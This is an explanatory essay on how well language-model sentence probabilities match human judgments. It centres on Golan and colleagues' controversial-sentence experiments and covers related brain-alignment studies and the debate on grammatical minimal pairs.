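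GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched human choices best, and GPT-2 was significantly better than every model except RoBERTa. BERT, XLM, the LSTM, the RNN and both frequency tables fell significantly below the noise ceiling, while GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA did not. The few hundred disputed sentences separated models that had looked the same on random sentences.

People also found these pairs harder. At least nine of the ten raters made the same choice on 36.6% of them, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs. Less agreement lowers the noise ceiling, so a model can come close to it with less accurate predictions of human choices.

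### Two rewrites of the same original

In the next condition, raters chose between the two rewrites from each triplet. The models' accuracies differed more than before. The RNN and the two frequency tables fell far below 50%, and GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were each significantly more accurate than the other six. When GPT-2 disagreed with any other model, raters sided with GPT-2 more often, and they sided with the two-word table less often than with any model it disagreed with. This time only GPT-2 was not significantly below the noise ceiling.

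Even GPT-2 made some terrible choices:

| Sentence | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can reach his stories on an instant | −64.92 | −59.98 | 10 |
| Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope | −40.45 | −90.87 | 0 |

A gap of 24.47 in log-probability means that GPT-2 assigned the second sentence about 40 billion times the probability of the first. Knowledge of video games would not justify so large a gap. Golan and colleagues chose their printed examples to show each model at its worst, so this one is not typical of GPT-2, but it shows how wrong the best of the nine models could be.

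It might seem that raters would have little to go on when both sentences are strange. In fact they agreed more than they did about ordinary sentences:

| Kind of pair | Pairs on which at least 9 of 10 raters agreed |
|---|---|
| Random real sentences | 52.2% |
| Disputed real sentences | 36.6% |
| Original and rewrite | 67.6% |
| Two rewrites | 60.0% |

If everyone had guessed, the figure would be about 2.1%. (The study gives 1.1%, which is the chance that nine or more raters agree on one particular sentence, and they could equally well agree on the other.)

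### The ranking over all trials

The overall ranking tests every model on every pair, including pairs that the search built for other models. To include the raters' confidence, each choice becomes a number from −2.5 (very confident in the first sentence) to +2.5 (very confident in the second). The model's corresponding number is the log-probability of the second sentence minus that of the first. Within each set, every number is then replaced by its rank in absolute value, with its original sign.

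Suppose a rater and two models judge three pairs, with these invented results:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Model A | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Model B | −3 | −1 | +2 |

A model's score is found by multiplying its rank by the rater's for each pair, adding the results, and dividing by the highest possible total, here 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Model A scores (9 − 1 + 4) / 14 = 0.86, and model B scores (−9 + 1 + 4) / 14 = −0.29. Both agree with the rater on two of the three pairs, but A disagrees on the pair where its preference and the rater's are weakest, whereas B disagrees on the pair where both are strongest.

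By this measure, Golan and colleagues found the following order:

1. GPT-2
2. RoBERTa
3. ELECTRA
4. BERT
5. XLM and the LSTM
6. The RNN, the 3-gram model and the 2-gram model

Every model, including GPT-2, was significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling. This analysis used more data and a finer measure than the one on the pairs of rewrites, where GPT-2 did not fall short, so the result on those pairs can't be taken as evidence that GPT-2 matched people.

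Only nine of each rater's 165 trials used ordinary sentences paired at random, so the ranking mostly reflects how well the models match human choices on unusual and disputed sentences.

### Token counts, rare words and related words

The sentences all have eight words, but their token counts vary, which might distort their scores. To check, Golan and colleagues predicted the raters' choices from three versions of each model's score: the plain log-probability, the log-probability divided by the number of tokens, and a version with a milder length correction. For models that process whole words, they used the number of characters instead. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.95 percentage points, and the order of the models stayed the same. Earlier work had found a larger benefit from such corrections, probably because its sentences differed much more in length.

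Applying the same correction to every model can be a mistake. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that length and word frequency affect models' probabilities, though people largely ignore both, and that a uniform correction assumes all models need the same adjustment. The check on token counts avoids this assumption by fitting separate weights for each model. But it doesn't correct for word frequency, and the models did differ from people in how word frequency affected them.

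In the pairs of rewrites, the RNN and the two frequency tables preferred sentences with rarer words than the raters did, while ELECTRA and XLM favoured common words. Golan's team also measured how closely related the words in each sentence were, using GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. GPT-2, the LSTM, the RNN and both frequency tables preferred sentences with less closely related words than the raters did, and ELECTRA preferred sentences with more closely related words.

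These biases are hard to attribute to one model. In a controversial pair, the two models rate opposite sentences as more likely, so if one leans towards rare words, the other leans towards common ones. Golan and colleagues make the same point about token counts. In 40 disputes with other transformers, GPT-2 rated the sentence with more tokens as more likely 24 times and the one with fewer only 3 times. They suggest this may be because the other models tend to rate short sentences with errors they can't detect as more likely than longer sentences that are fine.

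### How much the order can explain

The experiment can't establish that transformers are better models of human expectations than recurrent networks, because the transformers also had different training text. GPT-2 may have beaten the LSTM because of its design, its size or its training text. BERT and RoBERTa are easier to compare because they share a design. Golan and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did better because it trained only on predicting words, without BERT's extra task of judging whether one sentence follows another. But RoBERTa also trained for longer on more text, which could explain the result just as well.

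Golan and his co-authors accept this objection. They write that their results expose wrong predictions but don't readily explain them, and they propose training models specially so that only one thing differs at a time. The earlier paper *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) trained small versions of GPT-2 and an LSTM on the same text and used them to predict brain activity. The LSTM did better in most of the brain's language network, although GPT-2 gained more from training. That study measured brain activity rather than sentence choices, and its models had one to four layers, making them far smaller than the 48-layer GPT-2 in the ranking. Even so, its result is a reason not to assume that GPT-2's lead over the LSTM in the ranking comes from its design.

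A poor substitute for sentence likelihood could also have lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa and the other masked models, but not that of GPT-2.

The sentences are also all in English and eight words long. That is enough for most common constructions, but it leaves little room for dependencies between distant words, such as a verb agreeing with a subject many words earlier. A model with a short memory should do worst on such dependencies, so the frequency tables might well fall even further behind on longer sentences. The paper leaves longer sentences and other languages to future work.

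A more basic worry is that raters may not judge pairs of rewrites consistently. If one sentence has a grammatical error and the other is grammatical nonsense, raters might weigh the two faults differently from one another, or change their minds from one trial to the next, and then no single scale of probability would fit their answers. Golan and colleagues reply that in all the disputed conditions the noise ceiling was significantly above the models' accuracy, so the raters had shared preferences that the models didn't predict. This slightly overstates their results, since GPT-2 was not significantly below the ceiling on these pairs. The agreement figures are a better reply, because nine out of ten raters wouldn't agree on 60% of the pairs if they weighed the faults in wildly different ways. Raters may still be judging something other than probability, such as how easily they can make sense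 of a sentence, and a forced choice can't rule that out.

### The claim that GPT-2 matches the brain

GPT-2's failures are surprising given a well-known result from neuroscience. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. They ran each model on the sentences people had read or heard, fitted a linear regression to predict the brain responses from the model's internal activations, and tested the predictions on sentences left out of the fitting. The largest version of GPT-2, which Golan's team also used, predicted close to 100% of the explainable response in two datasets.

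In the third dataset, in which people listened to stories, GPT-2 reached 32%. The qualification "explainable" is important because brain recordings are noisy, and the ceilings that counted as 100% were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17 in the two datasets where GPT-2 did well.

Golan and colleagues offer two explanations for how a model could match the brain this closely and still prefer the sentence about the antelope. First, a regression can pick out whatever part of GPT-2's activations resembles the brain's responses, even if the probabilities GPT-2 produces don't resemble human judgments. Second, natural sentences are a lenient test, because a model can succeed on them by using features that merely correlate with what matters to people.

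A later paper, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed the same three datasets and suggests a simpler answer, that the match was never that close. In the original analysis, sentences from the same passage could appear in both the fitting and the test data. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can score well just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

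To see how much this mattered, they built a baseline that contained no information about language at all, only about which moments were close together. It predicted the brain responses about as well as GPT-2 or better in all three datasets. When they held out whole passages for testing instead, the baseline dropped to zero, as it had to, and GPT-2's score fell but stayed above zero. (*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) had already made this criticism.)

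Hadidi and colleagues found that simpler features also explained much of what remained. In each dataset, the position of a sentence or word, the rate at which words appeared and, in one dataset, GloVe's word representations together accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 explained. GPT-2-style models no longer did consistently better than masked or recurrent ones. This also removes some support for the ranking of the nine models, since Golan's team had cited the earlier brain results as agreeing with it. The criticism covers these three datasets, and Hadidi and colleagues say that many other brain studies avoid the problem.

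Stronger models might fit people better, a possibility that Golan's team left open. But at least one brain study, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), points the other way. It used surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it. For one of the datasets, however, it used only the surprisal of each sentence's last word, a much narrower measure than the probability of the whole sentence.

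### Brain responses to sentences that divide the models

Golan and colleagues predicted that brain studies would find large mismatches if they used sentences designed to challenge models. Rakocevic had built her sentence generator for this purpose. Hosseini, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2023), in *Teasing apart the representational spaces of ANN language models*, ran such a test with real sentences. They searched 8,409 sentences for the 200 on which the internal representations of seven models, including GPT-2, differed most. Eight people then listened to those sentences in a brain scanner.

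All seven models predicted the responses poorly, although the researchers had expected some to do better than others. The sentences' linguistic properties were not unusual, and people's responses to them were about as consistent as in the older comparison dataset, so noise doesn't seem to be the reason.

Part of the drop may come from that comparison. The older dataset consists of passages, and if the analysis split them in the way that Hadidi and colleagues criticise, the scores for that dataset were too high. The 200 new sentences did not come from shared passages, so their scores could not be inflated in this way. But Hosseini and colleagues also ran a test within the older dataset, choosing 100 sentences on which the models' representations were most alike, 100 at random and 100 on which they differed most. Predictions were best for the first set and worst for the last. This comparison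 is fairer, although the three sets could still differ in how many of their sentences came from the same passage.

Using sentences on which the models disagreed separated the models when people chose between sentences, but in the brain scanner it mostly turned up sentences on which every model did badly. This difference makes sense because a rater's choice always favours one of the two models, whereas two models' internal representations can differ greatly without either resembling the brain's.

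## Human choices between a real sentence and its rewrite

The clearest test of the nine models is the set of trials where raters chose between an original sentence and one of its rewrites, because a person wrote the original. Golan and colleagues think these choices come closest to the acceptability judgments that linguists have long collected.

Each of the 36 pairs of models was used to produce twenty of these sentence pairs, ten for each way of assigning the two roles. Ten raters judged every sentence pair, for a total of 7,200 choices. The search keeps only rewrites that the accepting model rates at least as probable as the original, so that model always predicts that raters will pick the rewrite. Raters picked it 15% of the time, but would have picked it at least half the time if their choices had matched the model's probabilities.

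### How often the rewrite won

Golan and colleagues give a figure for each of the 72 combinations of accepting and rejecting model. These are the averages for each model:

| Model | Raters chose the rewrite when this model accepted it | Raters chose the original when this model rejected the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.9% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | 28.3% | 90.6% |
| ELECTRA | 26.5% | 88.4% |
| BERT | 25.5% | 83.5% |
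| XLM | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| LSTM | 7.3% | 83.6% |
| RNN | 3.8% | 80.5% |
| 3-gram | 4.5% | 84.1% |
| 2-gram | 2.8% | 82.9% |

All nine models did worse than chance as accepting models. They also scored significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the result. The best four were right about a quarter of the time, and the RNN and the two frequency tables were right less than 5% of the time.

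Golan and colleagues single out the combination with GPT-2 accepting and the two-word table rejecting, where people chose the rewrite in 22 of 100 cases. The caption calls these cases sentence pairs, but each combination had only ten pairs, so they must be judgments, ten for each pair. One unusual pair can therefore change a combination's figure by up to ten points, so small differences between combinations mean little. Five combinations share the lowest figure, 1 in 100. Only the combination with RoBERTa accepting and XLM rejecting reached half, with raters choosing the rewrite 51 times.

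The LSTM's results count against the idea that a more thorough search partly explains the simpler models' very low figures. The program tried every word on the list when both models were fast, but took shortcuts when one was a transformer. When the LSTM accepted the rewrite, raters chose it 9% of the time if another fast model had rejected it and 6% of the time if a transformer had. If the shortcuts had produced better rewrites, raters should have chosen them more often in the transformer case.

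### Three pairs

GPT-2's printed example comes from the combination with 22 votes out of 100:

| Sentence | GPT-2 | 2-gram | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I always cover for him and make excuses | −36.46 | −106.95 | 10 |
| We either wish for it or ourselves do | −36.15 | −122.28 | 0 |

Dividing GPT-2's scores by the eight words and taking the exponential gives a perplexity per word:

original: exp(36.46 / 8) = exp(4.558) ≈ 95

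rewrite: exp(36.15 / 8) = exp(4.519) ≈ 92

The two sentences are about equally fluent when measured by GPT-2's perplexity, with the rewrite very slightly ahead, but all ten raters chose the original.

RoBERTa was the accepting model for the pair that differs by a single word. It scored the original, about never understanding boys, −46.88 and the version with "kiss" −46.75, which makes the rewrite about 1.14 times as probable. All ten raters again chose the original, but this mistake is much less serious because people do say that they will never kiss boys. The raters merely thought the original remark was more common.

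A forced choice records which sentence a rater thinks is more common, but not how much more common. If everyone believes that one sentence turns up twice as often as another, all ten raters will pick it, just as they would if it turned up a million times as often. So a unanimous vote shows that the difference is clear to people, but the ratio of probabilities may still be small. RoBERTa might be off by a factor of two or three on "kiss boys", while GPT-2's error on "ourselves do" is very likely much larger. The raters' confidence might help to distinguish such cases, but for individual pairs Golan and colleagues print only the votes.

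In the third pair, the raters unanimously preferred the rewrite:

| Sentence | ELECTRA (accepting) | RNN (rejecting) | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Sit at the front and break your neck | −34.65 | −44.18 | 0 |
| Rewrite: Stand near the cafe and sip your coffee | −34.46 | −65.55 | 10 |

This time the model that rejected the rewrite was wrong. The RNN rated the original almost two billion times as probable as the rewrite, an ordinary sentence about coffee, while ELECTRA scored the rewrite slightly higher. The original is a real Reddit comment that reads strangely out of context. Because the originals came from every band of probability, some were odd enough for a word-swapping program to improve. Raters chose the rewrite in 40 of the 100 judgments for this combination of models, so they preferred some other rewrites too.

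### Why a model does so much better when it rejects

The results in the last column of the first table look very different from those in the other columns. When GPT-2 was the rejecting model, the one used to lower the rewrite's probability, 91% of human choices agreed with it. Even the bigram model, which ranked last or nearly last in every other comparison on disputed sentences, agreed with 83% of choices in this role. No rejecting model scored significantly below the noise ceiling.

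The two-word table's 83% agreement with raters is much less impressive than it sounds, because the search ensures that the rejecting model always rates the original higher. That model is therefore right whenever raters choose the original, which they did 85% of the time overall. Always picking the original, without reading either sentence, would also score 85%. The table's 83% is not evidence of any knowledge of English beyond what it needed to prefer a real sentence.

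What needs explaining is why raters so rarely sided with the accepting model, even when its opponent was far cruder. Suppose each sentence has a "human" log-probability, the one that would fit people's expectations if anybody could measure it, and treat a model's score as that number plus an error. Going from original to rewrite, then:

change in a model's score = change in the human log-probability + change in the model's error

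In GPT-2's example, the score from GPT-2, the accepting model, rose by 0.31, and the score from the two-word table, the rejecting model, fell by 15.33. If people find the two sentences equally likely, the table is wrong by about 15. If the human log-probability also fell by 15, GPT-2 is wrong by about that much. If it fell by something in between, both models are partly wrong. Raters will tend to choose the original if the human log-probability fell at all, so they can side with the rejecting model even when it is much less accurate than the accepting one, as long as it is right some of the time about what makes a sentence worse.

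The search looks for sentences that score badly with one model without losing score with the other, so it selects sentences that the second model overrates. The original also has an advantage because a person wrote it, and most word swaps make a real sentence worse.

Consistent with this account, when GPT-2 accepted a rewrite that another transformer rejected, raters chose the rewrite 28% of the time, compared with 26% when the model that rejected it was one of the four simpler ones. The simpler models exposed GPT-2's mistakes about as well as the transformers did, so testing a single strong model doesn't require finding another of the same quality.

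It is less clear how much the weak rejecting model contributes to the damage. To find out, the experiment would have needed a third kind of rewrite, in which a program swaps words at random and checks only that the accepting model's score stays above the floor. If people disliked those rewrites just as much, the damage would come from the swapping alone, not from the rejecting model. Whatever the cause, the accepting model's score did not reflect the damage.

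BERT did about as well as GPT-2 at accepting rewrites (25.5% against 26.9%), although it had been clearly worse when raters compared two rewrites. The two models differed in which rewrites they rejected. With the same seven models accepting, raters chose the rewrite in 13% of judgments when BERT had rejected it and in 8% when GPT-2 had. BERT more often gave low scores to sentences that people liked, as the RNN did with the sentence about coffee.

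### Near-ties

Counting each choice as right or wrong makes the accepting models look worse than they are. The search asks the accepting model for no margin, and the margins are usually thin, as in five more of the printed pairs. All ten raters chose the original in each:

| Original | Rewrite | Change in accepting model's score | Change in rejecting model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ones I did required it | Many of the years I did done so | +0.20 (ELECTRA) | −5.36 (LSTM) |
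| You did a great job on cleaning them | She did a great job at do me | +0.49 (XLM) | −17.56 (RNN) |
| This logic has always seemed flawed to me | His cell has always seemed instinctively to me | +0.88 (LSTM) | −16.89 (RNN) |
| Most of my jobs have been like this | One of my boyfriend have been like this | +0.09 (3-gram) | −6.37 (LSTM) |
| They even mentioned that I offer white flowers | But even fancied that would logically contradictory philosophies | +0.14 (2-gram) | −55.17 (BERT) |

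A model that scores the wrong sentence only 0.09 higher than the other has made almost no prediction, yet it gets the same zero as a model that scores the wrong sentence far higher.

Giving half credit for a near-tie would be fairer. If all the pairs were near-ties, every accepting model would then score 50%, the same as tossing a coin. So despite GPT-2's accuracy of 27%, the experiment gives no reason to think that it is worse than guessing.

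But 50% is still a poor score on these pairs, because people had clear preferences between the sentences. A useful measure of naturalness should reflect such an obvious difference. XLM's score for "She did a great job at do me" does not, so a researcher who relied on it would have no warning that anything was wrong.

The models also made mistakes on pairs of sentences that they scored very differently. When raters compared two rewrites, the gaps between a model's scores were often large. ELECTRA rated "One gets less than a single soccer team" about 37,000 times as probable as "He healed faster than any professional sports player". BERT rated "This is the week you have been dying" about 240 times as probable as "That is the narrative we have been sold". All ten raters disagreed with the model in both cases. These are again worst cases, so they don't show how often a model is this wrong.

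The ranking over all trials is also less open to the objection, because a near-tie on the wrong side has little effect on it. No model reached the noise ceiling in that ranking.

The search could also be made stricter for the original and its rewrite by requiring the accepting model to score the rewrite at least 5 higher, which means rating it about 150 times as probable. Fewer originals would lead to a successful rewrite, and the number that did would help show how badly the accepting model can go wrong. If the model still accepted rewrites that people reject, indifference between the two sentences could not explain the result.

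### How much such sentences matter

Hardly anyone will write "We either wish for it or ourselves do", so readers may fairly ask why a model's score for it matters.

The accepting model's floor excludes almost all word salad. GPT-2 gives the original sentence in that pair a probability of about 1 in 7 quadrillion. The probabilities of all sequences can't add up to more than one, so at most about 7 quadrillion sequences can be at least that probable. The word list allows about 5 × 10³⁵ sequences of eight words, so fewer than one in 10¹⁹ can pass. The search still found bad sentences among those that pass, starting from originals in every band of probability.

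Golan and colleagues took this in their first version of the paper as evidence of "an abundance of imperfections" in what the models had learned. That is right if it means that overrated sentences are easy to find near real ones, but the experiment with rewrites can't show how much of a model's total probability goes to such sentences. GPT-2 might assign 1% or 30% of its probability to sentences that people would reject, and the search would succeed in both cases because it is designed to find exceptions. One could estimate the share by having GPT-2 write sentences at random and asking people which of them they would expect to encounter.

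So the results don't show that likelihood works poorly for ordinary sentences, and they don't contradict the models' good results on random pairs.

Problems can arise when text is selected for its score. A program might write a thousand candidate sentences and keep the one with the lowest perplexity, or a researcher might adjust a text generator until its perplexity drops. Neither process is meant to fool the scoring model, but if some candidates are good and others are merely overrated, picking the top score favours both kinds, and the overrated ones matter more as selection becomes stricter. The search for rewrites is an extreme case, with up to 29,157 candidates at each step and a second model steering the search towards bad ones. An example from research practice is the untrained generators that matched trained models on perplexity in 2026, which could be built without a rejecting model.

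The findings therefore give little reason to worry about using the score to compare a handful of human-written sentences. But they are a good reason to have people read some of the output when the score is used to rank systems whose designers can tune them against it.

### Models released since GPT-2

Golan and colleagues left open what would fix these mistakes. Better next-word predictors might be enough, and the first version of their paper names GPT-3 and its successors as candidates. Or models might also need to learn other things, such as how to represent the world and other people. Much larger models have appeared since then, so the first possibility is in principle easy to check.

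As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a re-test of these sentences on a model released after the original nine, or a new set of rewrites aimed at such a model. The percentages above therefore describe nine old models, not current ones. The study has had little follow-up in general. Golan's university lists only 13 Scopus citations for Golan and colleagues' article.

The researchers released their sentences, the raters' choices and their programs as *Code and data for "Testing the limits of natural language models"* (2023), a download of under 35 megabytes. The originals and rewrites come to 1,080 short sentences, which any model with downloadable weights could score in minutes. The project's code page, dpmlab's *contstimlang*, still lists only the original nine models as included, plus two variants that the study didn't use.

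Scoring the old sentences would be an incomplete test, though, because the search built each rewrite around the mistakes of one particular model. A current model might reject every one of them and still make other mistakes, which only a search aimed at that model would find. Because the old search did not target it, the current model would also face an easier test than the accepting model did, which fails whenever raters prefer the original.

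Another drawback of the old sentences is that they have been public since 2022. If a newer model's training text included the paper, the model might give "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher probability for that reason alone, which would make the model look worse than it is.

New rewrites avoid both problems but take more work. According to dpmlab, a single pair can take a few minutes to generate, and a set as large as the original needs a computing cluster with two graphics processors in each machine. A current model would run more slowly than GPT-2, and somebody would have to recruit new raters. But a first attempt could be small. The two-word table was enough to reveal weaknesses in GPT-2, so one could pair a current model with the same table, generate ten rewrites, and see whether ten people still prefer the originals.

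## What a difference in probability says about grammar and meaning

Most of the rewrites aren't minimal pairs, so the raters' choices don't show whether a model's mistake involved grammar. Linguists disagree about whether a difference in probability measures knowledge of grammar even for minimal pairs, and the answer affects how to interpret the rewrites too.

### 67,000 pairs from templates

The standard collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). They wrote 67 templates, each for one contrast in English grammar, and a program generated 1,000 pairs from each template using a list of about 3,000 words. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and either use the same words in a different order or differ in one word. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing would score 50%.

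| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2's score on this kind of pair | An individual person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many girls insulted themselves | Many girls insulted herself | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Rachelle had bought that chair | Rachelle had bought that chairs | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| The truck has clearly tipped over | The truck has ever tipped over | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

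Over all the pairs, GPT-2 scored 81.5% and individual people 88.6%. A majority vote of twenty people matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. A frequency table based on the four previous words scored 61.2%, so common word sequences alone aren't enough for a model to score well.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and often implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues admit that their program generated sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

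Passing one kind of pair doesn't show that a model has learned the rule behind it. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical, while "Brett knew that many waiters find" leaves "find" without an object. The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested tended to fail pairs like this one but did better on the reverse case, where the object is present and "what" is the mistake. A model that favored "that" over "what" regardless of whether the verb had an object would produce the same pattern.

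### Asking a model, or measuring it

Instead of comparing probabilities, one can ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They took 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked each model ten times per sentence, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were right 57% of the time. About 75% of the answers were "yes", and no model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When a sentence was repeated, the models changed their answer roughly one time in five. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were more accurate and much more consistent.

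Dentella and colleagues argue that someone who has learned a rule applies it reliably. An English speaker who knows that "I ate an apple" is right will reject "I eated an apple" every time. A system that accepts nearly every sentence and judges the rest inconsistently hasn't shown that it has learned the rule.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object that the question tests more than grammar, because answering it also requires knowing what "grammatically correct" means. A model whose training text never included the word "grammatical" could have learned every rule of English and still fail. So they wrote a matched partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities of the two. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on everything except sentences with one clause nested inside another,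 on which people had also done worse than chance. The differences in probability also predicted how many people had accepted each sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

They also questioned the grammaticality labels. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted them. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, found the same problem in a later paper by some of the same critics. By Goldberg and colleagues' count, ratings from 120 people contradicted the labels on six of seven example sentences, though one of the six was rated close to the middle of the scale. People rated "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which was labeled grammatical, about 2 out of 7. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences matched the labels on two of the seven,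 and on five when the researchers asked it to rate them as a professional linguist would.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in their *Reply to Hu et al.*, make a better argument than the one about the answer key. They argue that people can tell a sentence is ungrammatical without comparing it to another. If probability reflects grammar, most grammatical sentences should therefore fall above some threshold and most ungrammatical ones below it. The best possible threshold in the new data sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, about what the models had scored when asked directly. They say that testing models on pairs and people on single sentences holds the two to different standards.

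They also complain that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues scored replies too generously when they repeated the direct questions with newer models. The models had to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, and the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" counted as a C. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the results for pairs, which involve no replies.

For some models, asking no longer understates what they know, as researchers long assumed it always would. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested whether models understand emphasis marked by bold or italic type, and found that asking worked much better than using probabilities for some larger models. The paper's explanation is that models seldom emphasise words unprompted, so emphasis lowers the probability of a sentence whether or not it is in the right place. However, a model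 that is asked to choose may favour whichever option comes first, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders.

### The message and the mistake

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, whose paper on grammar and probability supplied the earlier example about the moon, set out to explain why pairs could work when thresholds don't. Their framework treats a sentence as the result of two steps. A speaker first picks a message and then puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

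P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. P(m) is how likely a speaker is to want to express m. P(g | m) is how likely the speaker is to follow the grammar, or to make an error, when expressing m. P(s | m, g) is how likely the resulting sentence is to be exactly s.

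To keep the mathematics simple, each message has exactly one correct wording. ("Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" therefore count as two messages.) Errors are rare, and a faulty sentence usually stays close to the correct one. The equation then reduces to something much easier to use:

correct sentence: log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

same message with one error: log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) − c

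Here c is the amount by which the error lowers the sentence's log probability. If speakers make an error 1% of the time, and there are 100 equally likely errors, each one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so c is log 10,000, or about 9.2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels out the message and leaves only c, which is the reason for using minimal pairs.

The moon example shows what happens when the message doesn't cancel. Combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" gives eight strings, three of them grammatical. Suppose that the message about one particular moon has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the message about several has 1 in 100 million (both invented), with the same error cost as before:

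| Sentence | Likeliest source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | One moon, no error | 1 in 1,000 |
| The moon emerge | One moon, one error | 1 in 10 million |
| The moons emerge | Several moons, no error | 1 in 100 million |

The ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the grammatical one below it, even though the error made it 10,000 times less probable. When GPT-2 ranks these two sentences the same way, it may still have learned that "The moon emerge" is wrong.

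It is not always clear whether two sentences express the same message. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues list seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, and their rule of one change per pair allows "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge". But their definition also requires the faulty sentence to be a likely slip for the same message, and "The moon emerge" is not a likely slip for "The moons emerge". A model's defender could use this looseness to dismiss almost any failure by claiming that the messages differ. To prevent this, someone has to judge whether the messages match without looking at the model's score.

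### Three predictions

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including those in BLiMP. For each language, they used a small GPT-2 model and a much larger Llama 3 model.

The probabilities of a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart should rise and fall together, because both depend on the message the sentences share. If only grammar mattered, every ungrammatical sentence would have a probability near zero, however ordinary its message. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. To check the role of meaning, the researchers used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning the sentences in each pair were. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart.

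A model that had learned no grammar would probably still give similar scores to two sentences that share nearly all their words, so similar scores are weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than they seem.

Second, the difference in probability within a pair should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. People's ratings also depend partly on whether the message is plausible, but that part cancels in the same way. The researchers used existing ratings on a seven-point scale for English pairs from a linguistics journal and Chinese pairs from a textbook. The two differences correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation fell as the paired sentences became less similar in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend. This test provides better evidence than the first because it connects the size of the difference in probability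 to people's judgments.

The third prediction, which responds to the argument about thresholds, is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC never rose above 0.75, although the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs.

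How can a model be good at one and bad at the other? In the simplified equations, a grammatical sentence beats an unrelated ungrammatical one only if

log P(its message) − log P(the other message) > −c

An imaginary model that subtracts exactly 9.2 from the log-probability for every error would get every minimal pair right. But if the log-probabilities of the messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which is modest for sentences of different lengths on different subjects, its AUC is only about 0.74. With a standard deviation of 20, the AUC drops to 0.63 because the messages vary more, even though the model treats errors the same way.

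So a failed threshold doesn't show whether a model knows grammar, since a model that ignored errors completely would also fail. The critics and the framework both predict that the threshold will fail, so evidence of grammatical knowledge has to come from the pairs.

### Correcting for length and rare words

If messages add too much variation, perhaps one can remove some of it. Length and word frequency are the obvious places to start, because both are easy to measure. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues compared five scores on unpaired English sentences:

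| Score | What it corrects for |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | Nothing |
| Log-probability, plus a fixed amount per token | Length |
| Log-probability, minus the summed log-frequencies of the tokens | Rare words, and length indirectly |
| The same, divided by the number of tokens | Rare words and length |
| Log-probability, divided by the number of tokens | Length |

The fixed amount in the second row is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The score then compares the language model with a process that picks every token at random. The third makes the same comparison with a process that picks common tokens more often. The fourth is known as SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

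SLOR = (log P(s) − Σ log p(w)) / N

where p(w) is how common the token w is by itself and N is the number of tokens. It measures how much the context helped the model predict each token, on average. The last score ranks sentences in the same order as perplexity.

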